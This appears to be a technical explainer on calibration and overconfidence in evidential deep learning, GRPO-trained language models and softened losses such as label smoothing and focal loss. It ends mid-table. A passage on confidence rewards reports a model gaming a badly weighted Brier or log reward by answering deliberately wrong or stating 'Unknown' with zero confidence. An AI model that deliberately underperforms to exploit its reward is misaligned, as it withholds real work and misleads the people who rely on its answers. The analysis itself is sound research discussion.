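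The penalty can help on noisy images. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, R-EDL, which keeps the penalty, did better than Re-EDL. At a moderate noise level, R-EDL classified 45.7% of the images correctly, compared with 44.2% for Re-EDL and 41.9% for plain EDL. The penalty's effect also depends on its weight. In EDL, a fixed weight of 0.001 gave a slightly higher AUPR than no penalty (84.79 against 84.50), while a fixed weight of 1 cut accuracy to 75%. The standard recipe avoids that failure by raising the weight gradually over the first ten epochs.

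### Detection is not calibration

All of these AUPR figures measure ranking, and a good ranking is compatible with any degree of overconfidence.

Testing the claim about overconfidence would require training two otherwise identical networks, one with the variance term and one without, and comparing each network's average confidence with its accuracy. Neither paper by Chen and colleagues gives ECE or Brier scores for such a pair, or reports how much evidence a network produces when only the variance term is removed, although the argument is about evidence. Re-EDL reports less evidence for the correct class than EDL without the penalty, 830 against 1,123. However, it also used a prior weight of 0.8, which alone lowers the evidence needed for any given probability by 20% and would account for most of the drop.

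The closest test in the ablation is the detection of misclassified CIFAR-10 images. Removing the variance term changed AUPR, which is also a ranking score, by at most 0.04 points in all four comparisons.

Chen and colleagues do give calibration results for whole methods on the CIFAR-10 test images:

| Method | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax network with temperature scaling | 1.1% | 0.184 |
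| EDL | 11.6% | 0.273 |
| I-EDL | 44.4% | 0.597 |
| R-EDL | 3.5% | 0.182 |
| Re-EDL | 5.7% | 0.150 |

R-EDL's ECE is far below EDL's, but removing the variance term may not be the full reason, because R-EDL also changed the prior weight to 0.1. There is also good reason to think that EDL's errors were not all overconfidence.

Overconfidence alone can produce an ECE no larger than the error rate, a limit reached when the network assigns 100% confidence to every prediction. Plain EDL had an error rate of 11.5% and an ECE of 11.6%. If overconfidence explained nearly all of that ECE, the network's confidence would have been close to 100% on every prediction, and its Brier score would have been about 0.23 instead of 0.27. At least some of the predictions must therefore have been underconfident. I-EDL had an error rate of 11.6%, so at least 33 points of its 44-point ECE came from underconfidence.

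Plots of the networks' confidence on familiar images agree with this calculation. Chen and colleagues observed that EDL, I-EDL and R-EDL all put many CIFAR-10 images at the very bottom of their confidence range, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty leaving those images with too little evidence. Re-EDL largely avoided the problem.

A smaller prior weight would correct underconfidence directly. If a ten-class network has evidence of 20 for one class and none for the rest, its confidence is 21/30 = 0.70 at λ = 1 and 20.1/21 ≈ 0.96 at λ = 0.1. The fall in ECE from 11.6% to 3.5% may therefore come entirely from the smaller prior weight making the network more confident. Temperature scaling on an ordinary softmax network gave the lowest ECE, though Re-EDL had a better Brier score.

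Chen and colleagues defend their preference for AUPR by pointing out that a useless classifier can have an ECE of zero. That is a fair criticism of ECE, but AUPR is a detection score and still isn't evidence about overconfidence. Their calibration figures don't cover unfamiliar images either, where calibration in the usual sense doesn't apply.

### Why the effect may be small

There are two mathematical reasons to expect little from removing the variance term. One is that the averaged loss approaches the ordinary loss at the mean as S grows, which Hayta and colleagues prove by expanding the loss around the mean of the Dirichlet. The part proportional to the distance from the mean averages out to zero, because the mean is the center of the distribution. The rest depends on the curvature of the loss and the spread of the Dirichlet, and the spread shrinks in proportion to 1/(S + 1).

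For squared error the curvature is constant, so the expansion is exact and the remainder is the variance term itself. With ten classes the term is at most 0.9/(S + 1). At a concentration of 295, which corresponds to the average evidence in plain EDL, this limit is 0.003, and the term is much smaller when most of the probability is on one class. Hayta and colleagues caution that their approximation is meant for high concentrations, so it is of little use for the start of training or for images with hardly any evidence.

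The other reason is the number of classes. Consider again a memorized training image, with all the evidence on the labeled class. For large S, the two parts of the loss are close to

error term: K(K − 1)λ²/S²

variance term: 2(K − 1)λ/S²

so the variance term is 2/(Kλ) times the error term, and the same ratio holds for their slopes. With two classes and λ = 1 the ratio is 1, which is why the variance term doubled the slope in the two-class example. With ten classes it is 0.2. If training moved the evidence directly, a slope 20% steeper would leave S only about 5% higher after the same number of steps. With 100 classes the ratio is 0.02.

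A smaller prior weight increases the variance term's share of the slope. With ten classes and λ = 0.1, the variance term contributes twice as much to the slope as the error term. An engineer who lowers the prior weight therefore has more reason to drop the variance term.

Removing the variance term appeared to help in the experiments without the KL penalty, which doesn't fit this account. Evidence was about four times higher without the penalty, so the two losses should have been closer than they were with it. The gains may be chance, or they may arise early in training, when evidence is still low. The few-image trials fit better, since training on 50 images may well leave the network with less evidence, but the first paper doesn't report how much.

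### A comparison on spoken words

Hayta and colleagues also compared the losses in practice by training a small speech network to recognize 30 spoken words. They discarded its most uncertain predictions until 99.9% of the remaining ones were correct, then measured the share of all test recordings whose predictions were both kept and correct. They ranked uncertainty either by vacuity or by entropy, which measures how evenly the predicted probabilities are spread over the classes.

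| Training loss | Ranked by entropy | Ranked by vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged squared error, KL penalty | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| Squared error of the mean | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Averaged cross-entropy, KL penalty | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Averaged cross-entropy, no penalty | 75.6% | 47.1% |
| Cross-entropy of the mean | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Ordinary softmax with cross-entropy | 88.4% | 62.0% |

Each figure averages five runs, and most of them vary by 5 points or more. With squared error, removing the variance term made no clear difference. However, this test doesn't isolate the effect of the variance term because, according to the list of model settings, the network trained on the mean also differed in having weight decay and no KL penalty.

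Cross-entropy seems to offer a cleaner comparison, since two of the networks differ only in whether the loss is averaged over the Dirichlet. Ranked by vacuity, the averaged version scored 47.1% and the unaveraged version 83.6%. Oddly, the unaveraged network's entropy and vacuity scores agree almost exactly, though it is listed as trained without the KL penalty. Among the other cross-entropy networks, that happens only with the penalty, but the network trained on the squared error of the mean, also listed without it, shows the same agreement. If the list of settings is right, averaging cross-entropy makes vacuity a much worse guide to mistakes. If the unaveraged network was trained with the penalty, the proper comparison is with 81.6%, and averaging hardly matters.

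These results also complicate the case against the KL penalty. Adding it to the ordinary softmax network raised the vacuity score from 62.0% to 80.4%, whereas dropping it improved OOD detection on CIFAR-10. Hayta and colleagues looked for mistakes on familiar words and tested no unfamiliar inputs. A penalty that ties vacuity to confidence could help with that task but make it harder to recognize images that belong to no class.

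### What the evidence measures

Removing the variance term only partly addresses Chen and colleagues' other complaint, that a Dirichlet concentrated at a point carries no information about uncertainty. The loss no longer favors a narrow distribution, but it doesn't favor the right spread either. Over many copies of the 70/30 image, parameters of 7 and 3 now have the same expected loss as 700 and 300, because both pairs give a mean of 0.70. On a memorized image, the error term still pushes the evidence toward infinity. The concentration that a Re-EDL network outputs therefore depends on its output function, its optimizer and how long it trained.

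This is part of a wider dispute about whether EDL measures uncertainty at all. Hayta and colleagues summarize two critical papers from 2024. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues found that EDL's uncertainty doesn't necessarily vanish with unlimited training data and depends heavily on settings the engineer chooses. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues accept that EDL can detect OOD inputs well but argue against reading its output as Bayesian uncertainty. Like Chen and colleagues, they would drop the KL penalty for OOD detection.

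Vacuity depends on settings such as the tunable prior weight λ. In the earlier example of a ten-class network with evidence of 20 for one class, vacuity is 0.33 at λ = 1 and 0.05 at λ = 0.1. For the five-class task with 20 training images per class, Chen and colleagues selected λ = 0.3 for R-EDL and λ = 1.2 for Re-EDL. Choosing λ on validation data is a sensible way to get a good ranking, but it means that vacuity values can't be compared between networks.

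Chen and colleagues defend EDL by pointing to its output function. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives the same probabilities (0.84, 0.11 and 0.04) for logits of 5, 3 and 2 as for 0, −2 and −3. Re-EDL instead applies softplus, a smooth function that turns any logit into a positive number and grows much more slowly than the exponential. It then adds λ to each result and divides by the total. With λ = 0.8, the first set of logits gives a vacuity of 0.19 and the second 0.73, so vacuity still reflects the overall size of the logits.

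In their CIFAR-10 tests, replacing softmax with this function raised mean AUPR from 81.3 to 85.5 with squared error and from 80.3 to 84.6 with cross-entropy. Each gain is about four times the largest gain from removing the variance term. Both came from ordinary losses applied to a single predictive distribution, which suggests that much of EDL's success at detection has little to do with averaging over a Dirichlet.

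Hayta and colleagues show that an ordinary softmax classifier is a kind of evidential network that uses the exponentials of its logits as Dirichlet parameters and adds no prior weight. The mean of this Dirichlet distribution is exactly the softmax output. Its concentration, S, is the sum of the parameters. Adding 1 to every logit multiplies S by 2.72 without changing any probability, so training with ordinary cross-entropy does not favor one concentration over another. They do not call the number of classes divided by S "vacuity", because without the added prior weight it can exceed 1.

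Tang and colleagues' 2026 redesign instead keeps the Dirichlet central. With the variance term removed, the Dirichlet can still collapse to a point on memorized images. The redesign prevents this by penalizing all evidence, but the weight of that penalty is another setting of the kind that Jürgens and colleagues criticize.

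## Training language models on expected reward

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary (words or pieces of words). At each step it gives every token a softmax probability and draws the next token from this distribution. Pretraining uses cross-entropy on existing text, with the token that came next as the label, so the expected loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding text.

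Developers often train the model further by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes its own answers, a program checks them (for example, against the known solution to a math problem), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximize is the expected reward:

J = Σ over answers π(y) × R(y)

where π(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, and R(y) is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

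Suppose the 70/30 image becomes a question with two possible answers, A and B, and the model answers A with probability p. It is right with probability 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), so the expected reward is 0.3 + 0.4p. This is the linear score, which is highest at p = 1. The table compares how strongly each objective pushes the logit gap between A and B, where a positive number means the gap widens.

| Probability of A | Expected reward | Push from expected reward | Push from cross-entropy |
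|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | +0.100 | +0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.580 | +0.084 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.660 | +0.036 | −0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.696 | +0.004 | −0.29 |

Training on expected reward drives the probability of A toward 1 even with unlimited copies of the image, whereas cross-entropy does so only if the network can memorize individual labels.

Always answering A is the best policy here, but p is then the probability that the model answers A and no longer reflects how often A is correct. As a measure of confidence, p is 30 percentage points too high.

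### Token probability, sequence probability and stated confidence

"Confidence" can mean several things in a language model. A token probability is the softmax output for one token. A sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities over a whole response, so it shrinks with length. For example, 200 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each give a sequence probability of about 0.13. The sequence probability is also lower than the probability of the answer itself, because the model could phrase the same answer differently.

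Stated confidence is a number the model writes in its response, such as "Confidence: 0.83". This number need not match any of the probabilities the model used to generate it; for example, a model can be 99% likely to write "0.83".

Two further measures use token probabilities but avoid the problem of length. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all the allowed labels. For open-ended answers, they ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

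The 70/30 calculation applies to the total probability of each answer, summed over all the ways of writing it. A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so it doesn't directly train the model to state its confidence accurately.

### How GRPO changes measured confidence

Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets an advantage:

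advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on math problems. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 over about 120 steps. The paper describes this figure as a sequence probability, but it is probably an average per token, because a 500-token solution would need an average token probability of about 0.9997 to reach a sequence probability of 0.88.

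They also tested the model on five sets of competition problems. In the table, the overconfident part is meant to count only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and AUROC compares the confidence of right answers with that of wrong answers.

| Confidence measure | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfident part | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 0.80 |
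| Token probabilities | After GRPO | 60.4% | 24.8% | 36.2% | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 43.5% | 42.6% | 0.61 |
| Stated confidence | After GRPO | 57.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 0.53 |

Ma and colleagues say the rise from 31.2% to 36.2% was on AIME24, a set of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. In their full results, however, those figures are averages over all five sets, and the rise on AIME24 is from 43.1% to 50.5%.

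Neither rise is reliable evidence. Under Ma and colleagues' formula, the overconfident part of ECE can't exceed the total, yet the reported overconfident part is 36.2% and the reported ECE is 24.8%. The average confidence is also inconsistent with the reported ECE. After training, the model solved 42.5% of the AIME24 problems, so an average confidence of 0.98 on them would require an ECE of at least 55%, but the reported figure is 37.0%. The confidence may come from different questions or a different calculation.

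ECE fell for both measures because accuracy improved, but confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for stated confidence was 0.53, hardly better than guessing.

Xie and colleagues compared the two objectives more directly. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B with cross-entropy and another with GRPO on the same data, and averaged the results over seven tasks. The model's developer had already trained it with GRPO, so the experiment measures the effect of additional reinforcement learning rather than the effect of introducing it.

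| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 16.3% | 0.806 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5% | 0.809 |
| Cross-entropy | 82.0% | 3.4% | 0.879 |

GRPO lowered expected calibration error by 2.8 points here, about as much as it raised accuracy, although Xie and colleagues describe it as degrading the reliability of confidence. Stronger evidence for their view is that training with cross-entropy on the same data nearly eliminated the calibration error.

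The pattern of the remaining error also fits the linear score. In the original model, confidence was close to 0 at low accuracy and jumped almost to 1 once accuracy passed a threshold. After further GRPO training, the jump on a set of trivia questions came at about 50% accuracy. The training data included questions about whether an answer was correct. If the reward for "Yes" or "No" depends only on being right, the best policy is to say "Yes" with certainty when the answer is more likely right than wrong, and "No" with certainty otherwise.

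Such extreme confidence is hard to use for deciding when a model should search for information. Xie and colleagues built a system that searches for documents when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of trivia questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%. After cross-entropy training, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

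### Why one right answer displaces another

Without a term rewarding variety, maximizing expected reward forces a model to put all its probability on a single response only if that response alone earns the highest reward. If two responses are both right and each earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is 1 whether the model always writes the first, always writes the second or mixes them in any proportion. Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence is built into the objective, and they state that every optimum without such a term puts all the probability on one response. However, their longer proof shows only that doing so is among the best solutions.

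Even a math problem with one correct answer has many correct written solutions. The objective therefore rewards certainty about the final answer but rewards every way of reaching it equally. If training still converges on one solution, the cause must be the training process rather than the objective.

A small calculation shows one such cause. Suppose there are two right responses, X and Y, and one wrong one, each with its own logit. Gradient ascent on the expected reward raises each logit at a rate of

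π(y) × (R(y) − J)

so a response that is already likely gains faster than an equally good but rarer one. Starting from probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, the logit of X rises three times as fast as that of Y.

| Probability of X | Probability of Y | Probability of the wrong response | X relative to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 8 to 1 |
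| 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 11 to 1 |

If training continued forever, X would end up with all the probability, although Y is just as good. Progress slows greatly as wrong responses disappear, because a right response's advantage over the average shrinks toward zero. With a large group of responses, GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds up training without changing its path. By the last row, the division makes each step about ten times as large.

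Another cause of overconfidence is that a real model shares its weights across all questions. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) studied the feature vector, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. In two models, the vectors for different texts pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 (1 means the same direction). Tomihari proves that if no two vectors point in opposing directions, one part of each rewarded update raises the sampled token's logit more than any other token's, whatever text the model is reading. Likely tokens are sampled most often, so these updates tend to reinforce the model's existing preferences.

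The loss of alternatives matters when a question has several good answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to diagnose patients from brief descriptions that fit more than one disease. After ordinary RLVR, only 62% of the diagnoses in a set of three samples were distinct. They then trained the model to list three different diagnoses in one response and rewarded it for each correct one. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 62% to 79%, but the accuracy of a single chosen diagnosis fell from 50% to 42%.

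### Random outcomes

Rewarding a stated probability with a proper score should fix the problem on the 70/30 image. The model writes a probability q for A and receives the negative cross-entropy as its reward, so the expected reward is highest at q = 0.70.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that GRPO still produced highly overconfident models with this reward. They trained language models to predict random yes-or-no outcomes, using synthetic data and biological experiments. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) gave well-calibrated predictions with the same reward. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation fixed its miscalibration.

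To see how the division does this, suppose the model makes a group of two predictions for the probability of A, 0.68 and 0.72, and the right value is 0.70. Training should favor neither, because they are equally far from it.

| Label | How often | Reward of 0.72 relative to the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 in 10 | +0.029 | +1 |
| B | 3 in 10 | −0.067 | −1 |

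Without the division, seven gains of 0.029 balance three losses of 0.067. With it, every gain and loss has size 1, so the seven gains outweigh the three losses and training favors 0.72. The same happens around any other value, because the division removes the larger penalty that the logarithm assigns to a confident mistake. For closely spaced predictions, the average push is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 wherever they lie. This equals the slope of the linear score and leads to q = 1.

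So GRPO can produce overconfidence even when the reward is a strictly proper score. An engineer who wants a model to forecast uncertain events should remove the division or use an algorithm without it.

### Entropy bonuses

Another approach is to reward variety directly by adding α × entropy to the reward. The entropy of the predictive distribution measures its variety, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Researchers often use this bonus to try to prevent entropy collapse, a steep fall in entropy during training.

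On the 70/30 question, the bonus makes the best logit gap finite:

best gap = 0.4/α

With α = 0.1 the best probability for A is 0.98, and with α = 0.47 it is 0.70. But no single α is right for every question. If the frequencies were 90/10, α = 0.47 would give A a probability of about 0.85 instead of 0.90. When two responses are equally good, any positive α makes splitting probability evenly between them better than always choosing one.

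Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 math problems, setting α to −0.001, 0, 0.001 or 0.002. A negative α rewards low entropy. Plain GRPO raised the probabilities the model assigned to both its right and its wrong responses, and narrowed the gap between the two. Both effects were strongest at α = −0.001 and weakened steadily as α increased.

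Jin and colleagues set α themselves, so their result is better evidence that entropy affects overconfidence than a correlation across unrelated models would be. However, they compared average log probabilities per token and did not report ECE for the four settings, so the size of the calibration benefit is unknown. With a bonus of 0.002, the best probability for A on the 70/30 question would still be indistinguishable from 1. Their bonus may therefore have worked mainly by slowing the collapse or by preserving alternatives of equal value, although GRPO's rescaled rewards make the two values of α hard to compare.

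Preserving entropy does not have to reduce accuracy. In another run, Jin and colleagues adjusted α automatically, raising it whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on AIME24 kept improving and ended higher than in the run without a bonus, where it had leveled off early.

Jin and colleagues also prevented the collapse without a bonus. GRPO normally stops raising a token's probability in each round of updates once it has grown by 20%. This limit restricts rare tokens, since a token at 0.01 can only reach 0.012. It never affects a token at 0.90, because a 20% increase would take its probability above 1. When they raised the limit to 28%, entropy increased during training. This may not work for other models, since Ma and colleagues also used 28% and their model's confidence still rose to 0.98.

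A penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits certainty. If the model starts at a probability of 0.70 and the penalty has a weight of λ, the best logit gap is 0.85 + 0.4/λ. With a weight of 0.1, the best probability is still 0.99. Ma and colleagues set this weight to zero, so nothing in their reward limited certainty.

### Rewards for stated confidence

The remaining remedies leave the answer's probability alone and train the model to state a separate confidence. Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts a Brier term from the reward for correctness:

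reward = r − (q − r)²

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. On the 70/30 question, answering A with a stated confidence of 0.70 earns 0.49 on average. Claiming certainty lowers this to 0.40, and answering B with a confidence of 0.30 earns only 0.09. The model can always answer A and still state the correct frequency.

Damani and colleagues report that RLCR substantially improves calibration with no loss in accuracy. Ma and colleagues retested it on Qwen3-8B and found a trade-off. Here are the averages over their five sets of math problems:

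| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, with a request for confidence | 57.4% | 37.2% |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 13.9% |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 12.8% |

The average loss in accuracy was only 0.9 points, but the loss on AIME24 was 7.2 points, or about two of its 30 problems. GRPO without a request for confidence was 60.4% accurate. RLCR looks worse against that figure, but the comparison combines the effect of the reward with that of the different prompt.

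Ma and colleagues developed Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), which rewards the solution for correctness and the stated confidence for calibration, and applies each reward only to the corresponding tokens. When they removed this separation, ECE rose to 25.8% and accuracy fell to 57.3%.

Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than this result. They prove that when a model is overconfident, the gradient that improves accuracy opposes the one that improves calibration. However, the proof treats accuracy as fixed, even though training raises it, which also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the proof includes this effect and the calibration error is squared, the two gradients agree.

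DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper score either, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers in its group. If 70% of the group is right, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell which of its answers are right then gets the highest expected reward by always stating 0.85, 15 points above its actual accuracy of 70%.

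Using the group's share alone would make 0.70 the best response in this example, but that version had a higher ECE in Ma and colleagues' experiments (20.9% against 12.8%). One possible reason is that the model can partly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and a target shared by the whole group doesn't reward it for doing so.

Tan and colleagues also show that a model can exploit a badly weighted confidence reward. Suppose the Brier term in RLCR has a weight of k. A model that has a probability p of being right, and states it, earns

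p − k × p(1 − p)

on average. With k = 1 this equals p², so a better answer always earns more. With k = 2 it is negative whenever p is below 0.5. On a question the model would get right 30% of the time, an honest attempt earns −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. A logarithmic penalty with a weight of 1 makes deliberate failure worthwhile for any p below about 0.65.

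They tested these rewards on Qwen 2.5 (3B), using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the model's accuracy on questions about a set of documents. The harder questions had relevant documents missing.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier term, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier term, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
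| Logarithmic term, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With k = 2, the model lost proportionally more accuracy on the harder questions, as the formula predicts. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of math problems but had little effect on another. Tan and colleagues do not explain the difference. By the end of some runs, the model had learned to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated.

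## Label smoothing, entropy penalties and focal loss

The entropy bonus in reinforcement learning counteracts a reward that favors certainty. Supervised training can use the same bonus, but expected cross-entropy is already lowest when the predictions match the true probabilities. In the ideal case, label smoothing, entropy penalties and focal loss therefore make the classifier underconfident. They can still improve calibration, because a network trained on one label per image tends to be overconfident and the two errors partly cancel.

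### Three ways to discourage certainty

Label smoothing keeps cross-entropy but changes the labels. It removes a share ε of the probability from the one-hot label and spreads it evenly over all K classes, so the target for class k becomes

(1 − ε) × yₖ + ε/K

With two classes and ε = 0.1, an image labeled A has targets of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. Mukhoti and colleagues spread ε over the wrong classes only, which would make the targets 0.90 and 0.10. With many classes, the two versions are nearly the same.

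An entropy penalty keeps the one-hot label and subtracts a multiple β of the prediction's entropy from the loss:

−ln(p of the true class) − β × entropy

Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the probability p of the true class rises:

−(1 − p)^γ × ln p

Focal loss was designed to stop easy examples from dominating the training of object detectors. It multiplies each example's cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the predicted probability of the true class. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 contributes 1% of its cross-entropy, while one with p = 0.1 contributes 81%.

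The table shows the probability of A that minimizes each loss, first over many copies of the 70/30 image and then on a single copy labeled A. These figures are calculations from the formulas, not published results.

| Loss | Many copies, 70% labeled A | One copy labeled A |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.70 | 1 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Entropy penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.99995 |
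| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.58 | 1 |

With unlimited data, label smoothing and the entropy penalty would make a network underconfident on this image by about 2 percentage points, and focal loss by 12.

The last column matters more for a network that memorizes its training images. Label smoothing stops the logit gap at 2.9, while the entropy penalty stops it at 1/(βp), or about 10, which hardly limits confidence. Holding the prediction for the memorized copy at 0.95 would require a penalty weight β of 0.36, which would lower the loss-minimizing prediction for the 70/30 image to 0.65.

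Focal loss sets no limit on a memorized image, but it slows the approach to certainty. Its slope with respect to the logit gap is the cross-entropy slope multiplied by

(1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) × ln p

With γ = 2, this factor is 1.07 at p = 0.01, 0.60 at p = 0.5 and 0.0003 at p = 0.99. Focal loss therefore corrects a confident mistake about as strongly as cross-entropy does, while squared error corrects it more weakly. Once the network is nearly certain of the correct class, focal loss pushes far more weakly than either cross-entropy or squared error. In the simplified setting where the gap grows as ln t under cross-entropy, it grows as a third of ln t under focal loss.

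Mukhoti and colleagues also interpret focal loss as an implicit entropy penalty, because they prove that it is never smaller than a loss with an entropy penalty of weight γ. But the bound is loose. An entropy penalty of weight 2 would hold the predicted probability for the memorized copy at 0.68, whereas focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at a probability of 1.

### The proper loss inside focal loss

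Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, found a more exact explanation. They proved that focal loss is a proper loss applied to a sharpened version of the network's prediction. For two classes, a reported probability q is sharpened to

1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^γ × [(1 − q) − γq ln q] / [q − γ(1 − q) ln(1 − q)])

With γ = 2, this map turns 0.58 into 0.70. Adding the map to the network as a final layer would make the loss on that layer's output proper and leave training unchanged. Focal loss makes the network underconfident because the network's reported probabilities have not passed through the map.

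The same gap can make the reported probabilities correct after overfitting. Suppose overfitting raises the sharpened probability for the 70/30 image from 0.70 to 0.91. The reported probability then rises from 0.58 to the correct value, 0.70. The network stays underconfident if it overfits less than this and becomes overconfident if it overfits more.

For two classes, the map is almost the same as temperature scaling with

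1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85

which gives T = 0.36 for γ = 2. Komisarenko and Kull suggest that this explains why networks trained with focal loss need little correction. Networks trained with cross-entropy typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5. If the proper part of focal loss overfits just as much, and the map acts like a temperature of 0.4 to 0.5, the two roughly cancel.

That arithmetic works less well with many classes. If a network trained with γ = 3 on 100 classes reports 0.70 for one class and spreads the rest evenly, the formula for many classes sharpens 0.70 to 0.96, equivalent to a temperature of 0.69. The cross-entropy networks that Mukhoti and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 needed temperatures of about 2.2, so by this account focal networks should need about 1.5. They needed only 1.0 to 1.2. The proper part of focal loss probably causes less overfitting than cross-entropy, as its weak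 slope near certainty suggests.

### The early experiments

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, showed that label smoothing could do about as much for calibration as temperature scaling:

| Task and network | ECE, cross-entropy | After temperature scaling | Label smoothing, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 15.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% (ε = 0.05) |
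| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 7.1% | 2.2% | 3.5% (ε = 0.1) |
| English–German translation, Transformer | 5.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% (ε = 0.1) |

On the translation task, changing the temperature of the smoothed network made its calibration worse. Smoothing lowered ECE and improved the translations, but it raised cross-entropy, a strictly proper scoring rule, on held-out text. Cross-entropy remained higher than with ordinary labels whatever temperature Müller and colleagues applied to either network.

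A year later, Mukhoti and colleagues included label smoothing and focal loss in their comparison on 11 pairs of dataset and network. Here are six of the pairs and the average over all 11, with ε = 0.05 and γ = 3:

| Dataset and network | Smoothing, before scaling | Focal, before | Cross-entropy, after | Smoothing, after | Focal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 12.9% | 4.2% | 4.3% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
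| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.2% | 1.9% | 5.5% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| Newsgroup posts, convolutional network | 4.8% | 8.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Movie reviews, Tree-LSTM | 4.8% | 16.1% | 2.6% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Average of all 11 pairs | 6.6% | 4.8% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 1.9% |

Before scaling, both losses had a much lower average ECE than cross-entropy, which averaged 11.8%. After scaling, label smoothing had a higher ECE than cross-entropy on all 11 pairs, while focal loss had a lower one on eight.

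Label smoothing and focal loss sometimes made networks underconfident. On Tiny-ImageNet, the smoothed network had almost the same ECE as the cross-entropy network (15.3%), but its fitted temperature was 0.7, so its predictions needed sharpening. The focal network for movie reviews also needed sharpening, with a temperature of 0.5. Mukhoti and colleagues also tried a schedule that uses γ = 5 when the true class has a probability below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. It lowered the average ECE slightly, to 4.0% before temperature scaling and 1.7% after.

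### Worse after correction

In 2021, Wang, Feng and Zhang, in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that softened networks are better calibrated but harder to calibrate further. They trained a ResNet-32 on three image datasets and a smaller convolutional network on newsgroup posts, five times with each loss. These are the ECEs:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy, before scaling | Smoothing, before | Focal, before | Cross-entropy, after | Smoothing, after | Focal, after |
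|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 3.03% | 1.84% | 1.01% | 0.72% | 1.35% | 0.80% |
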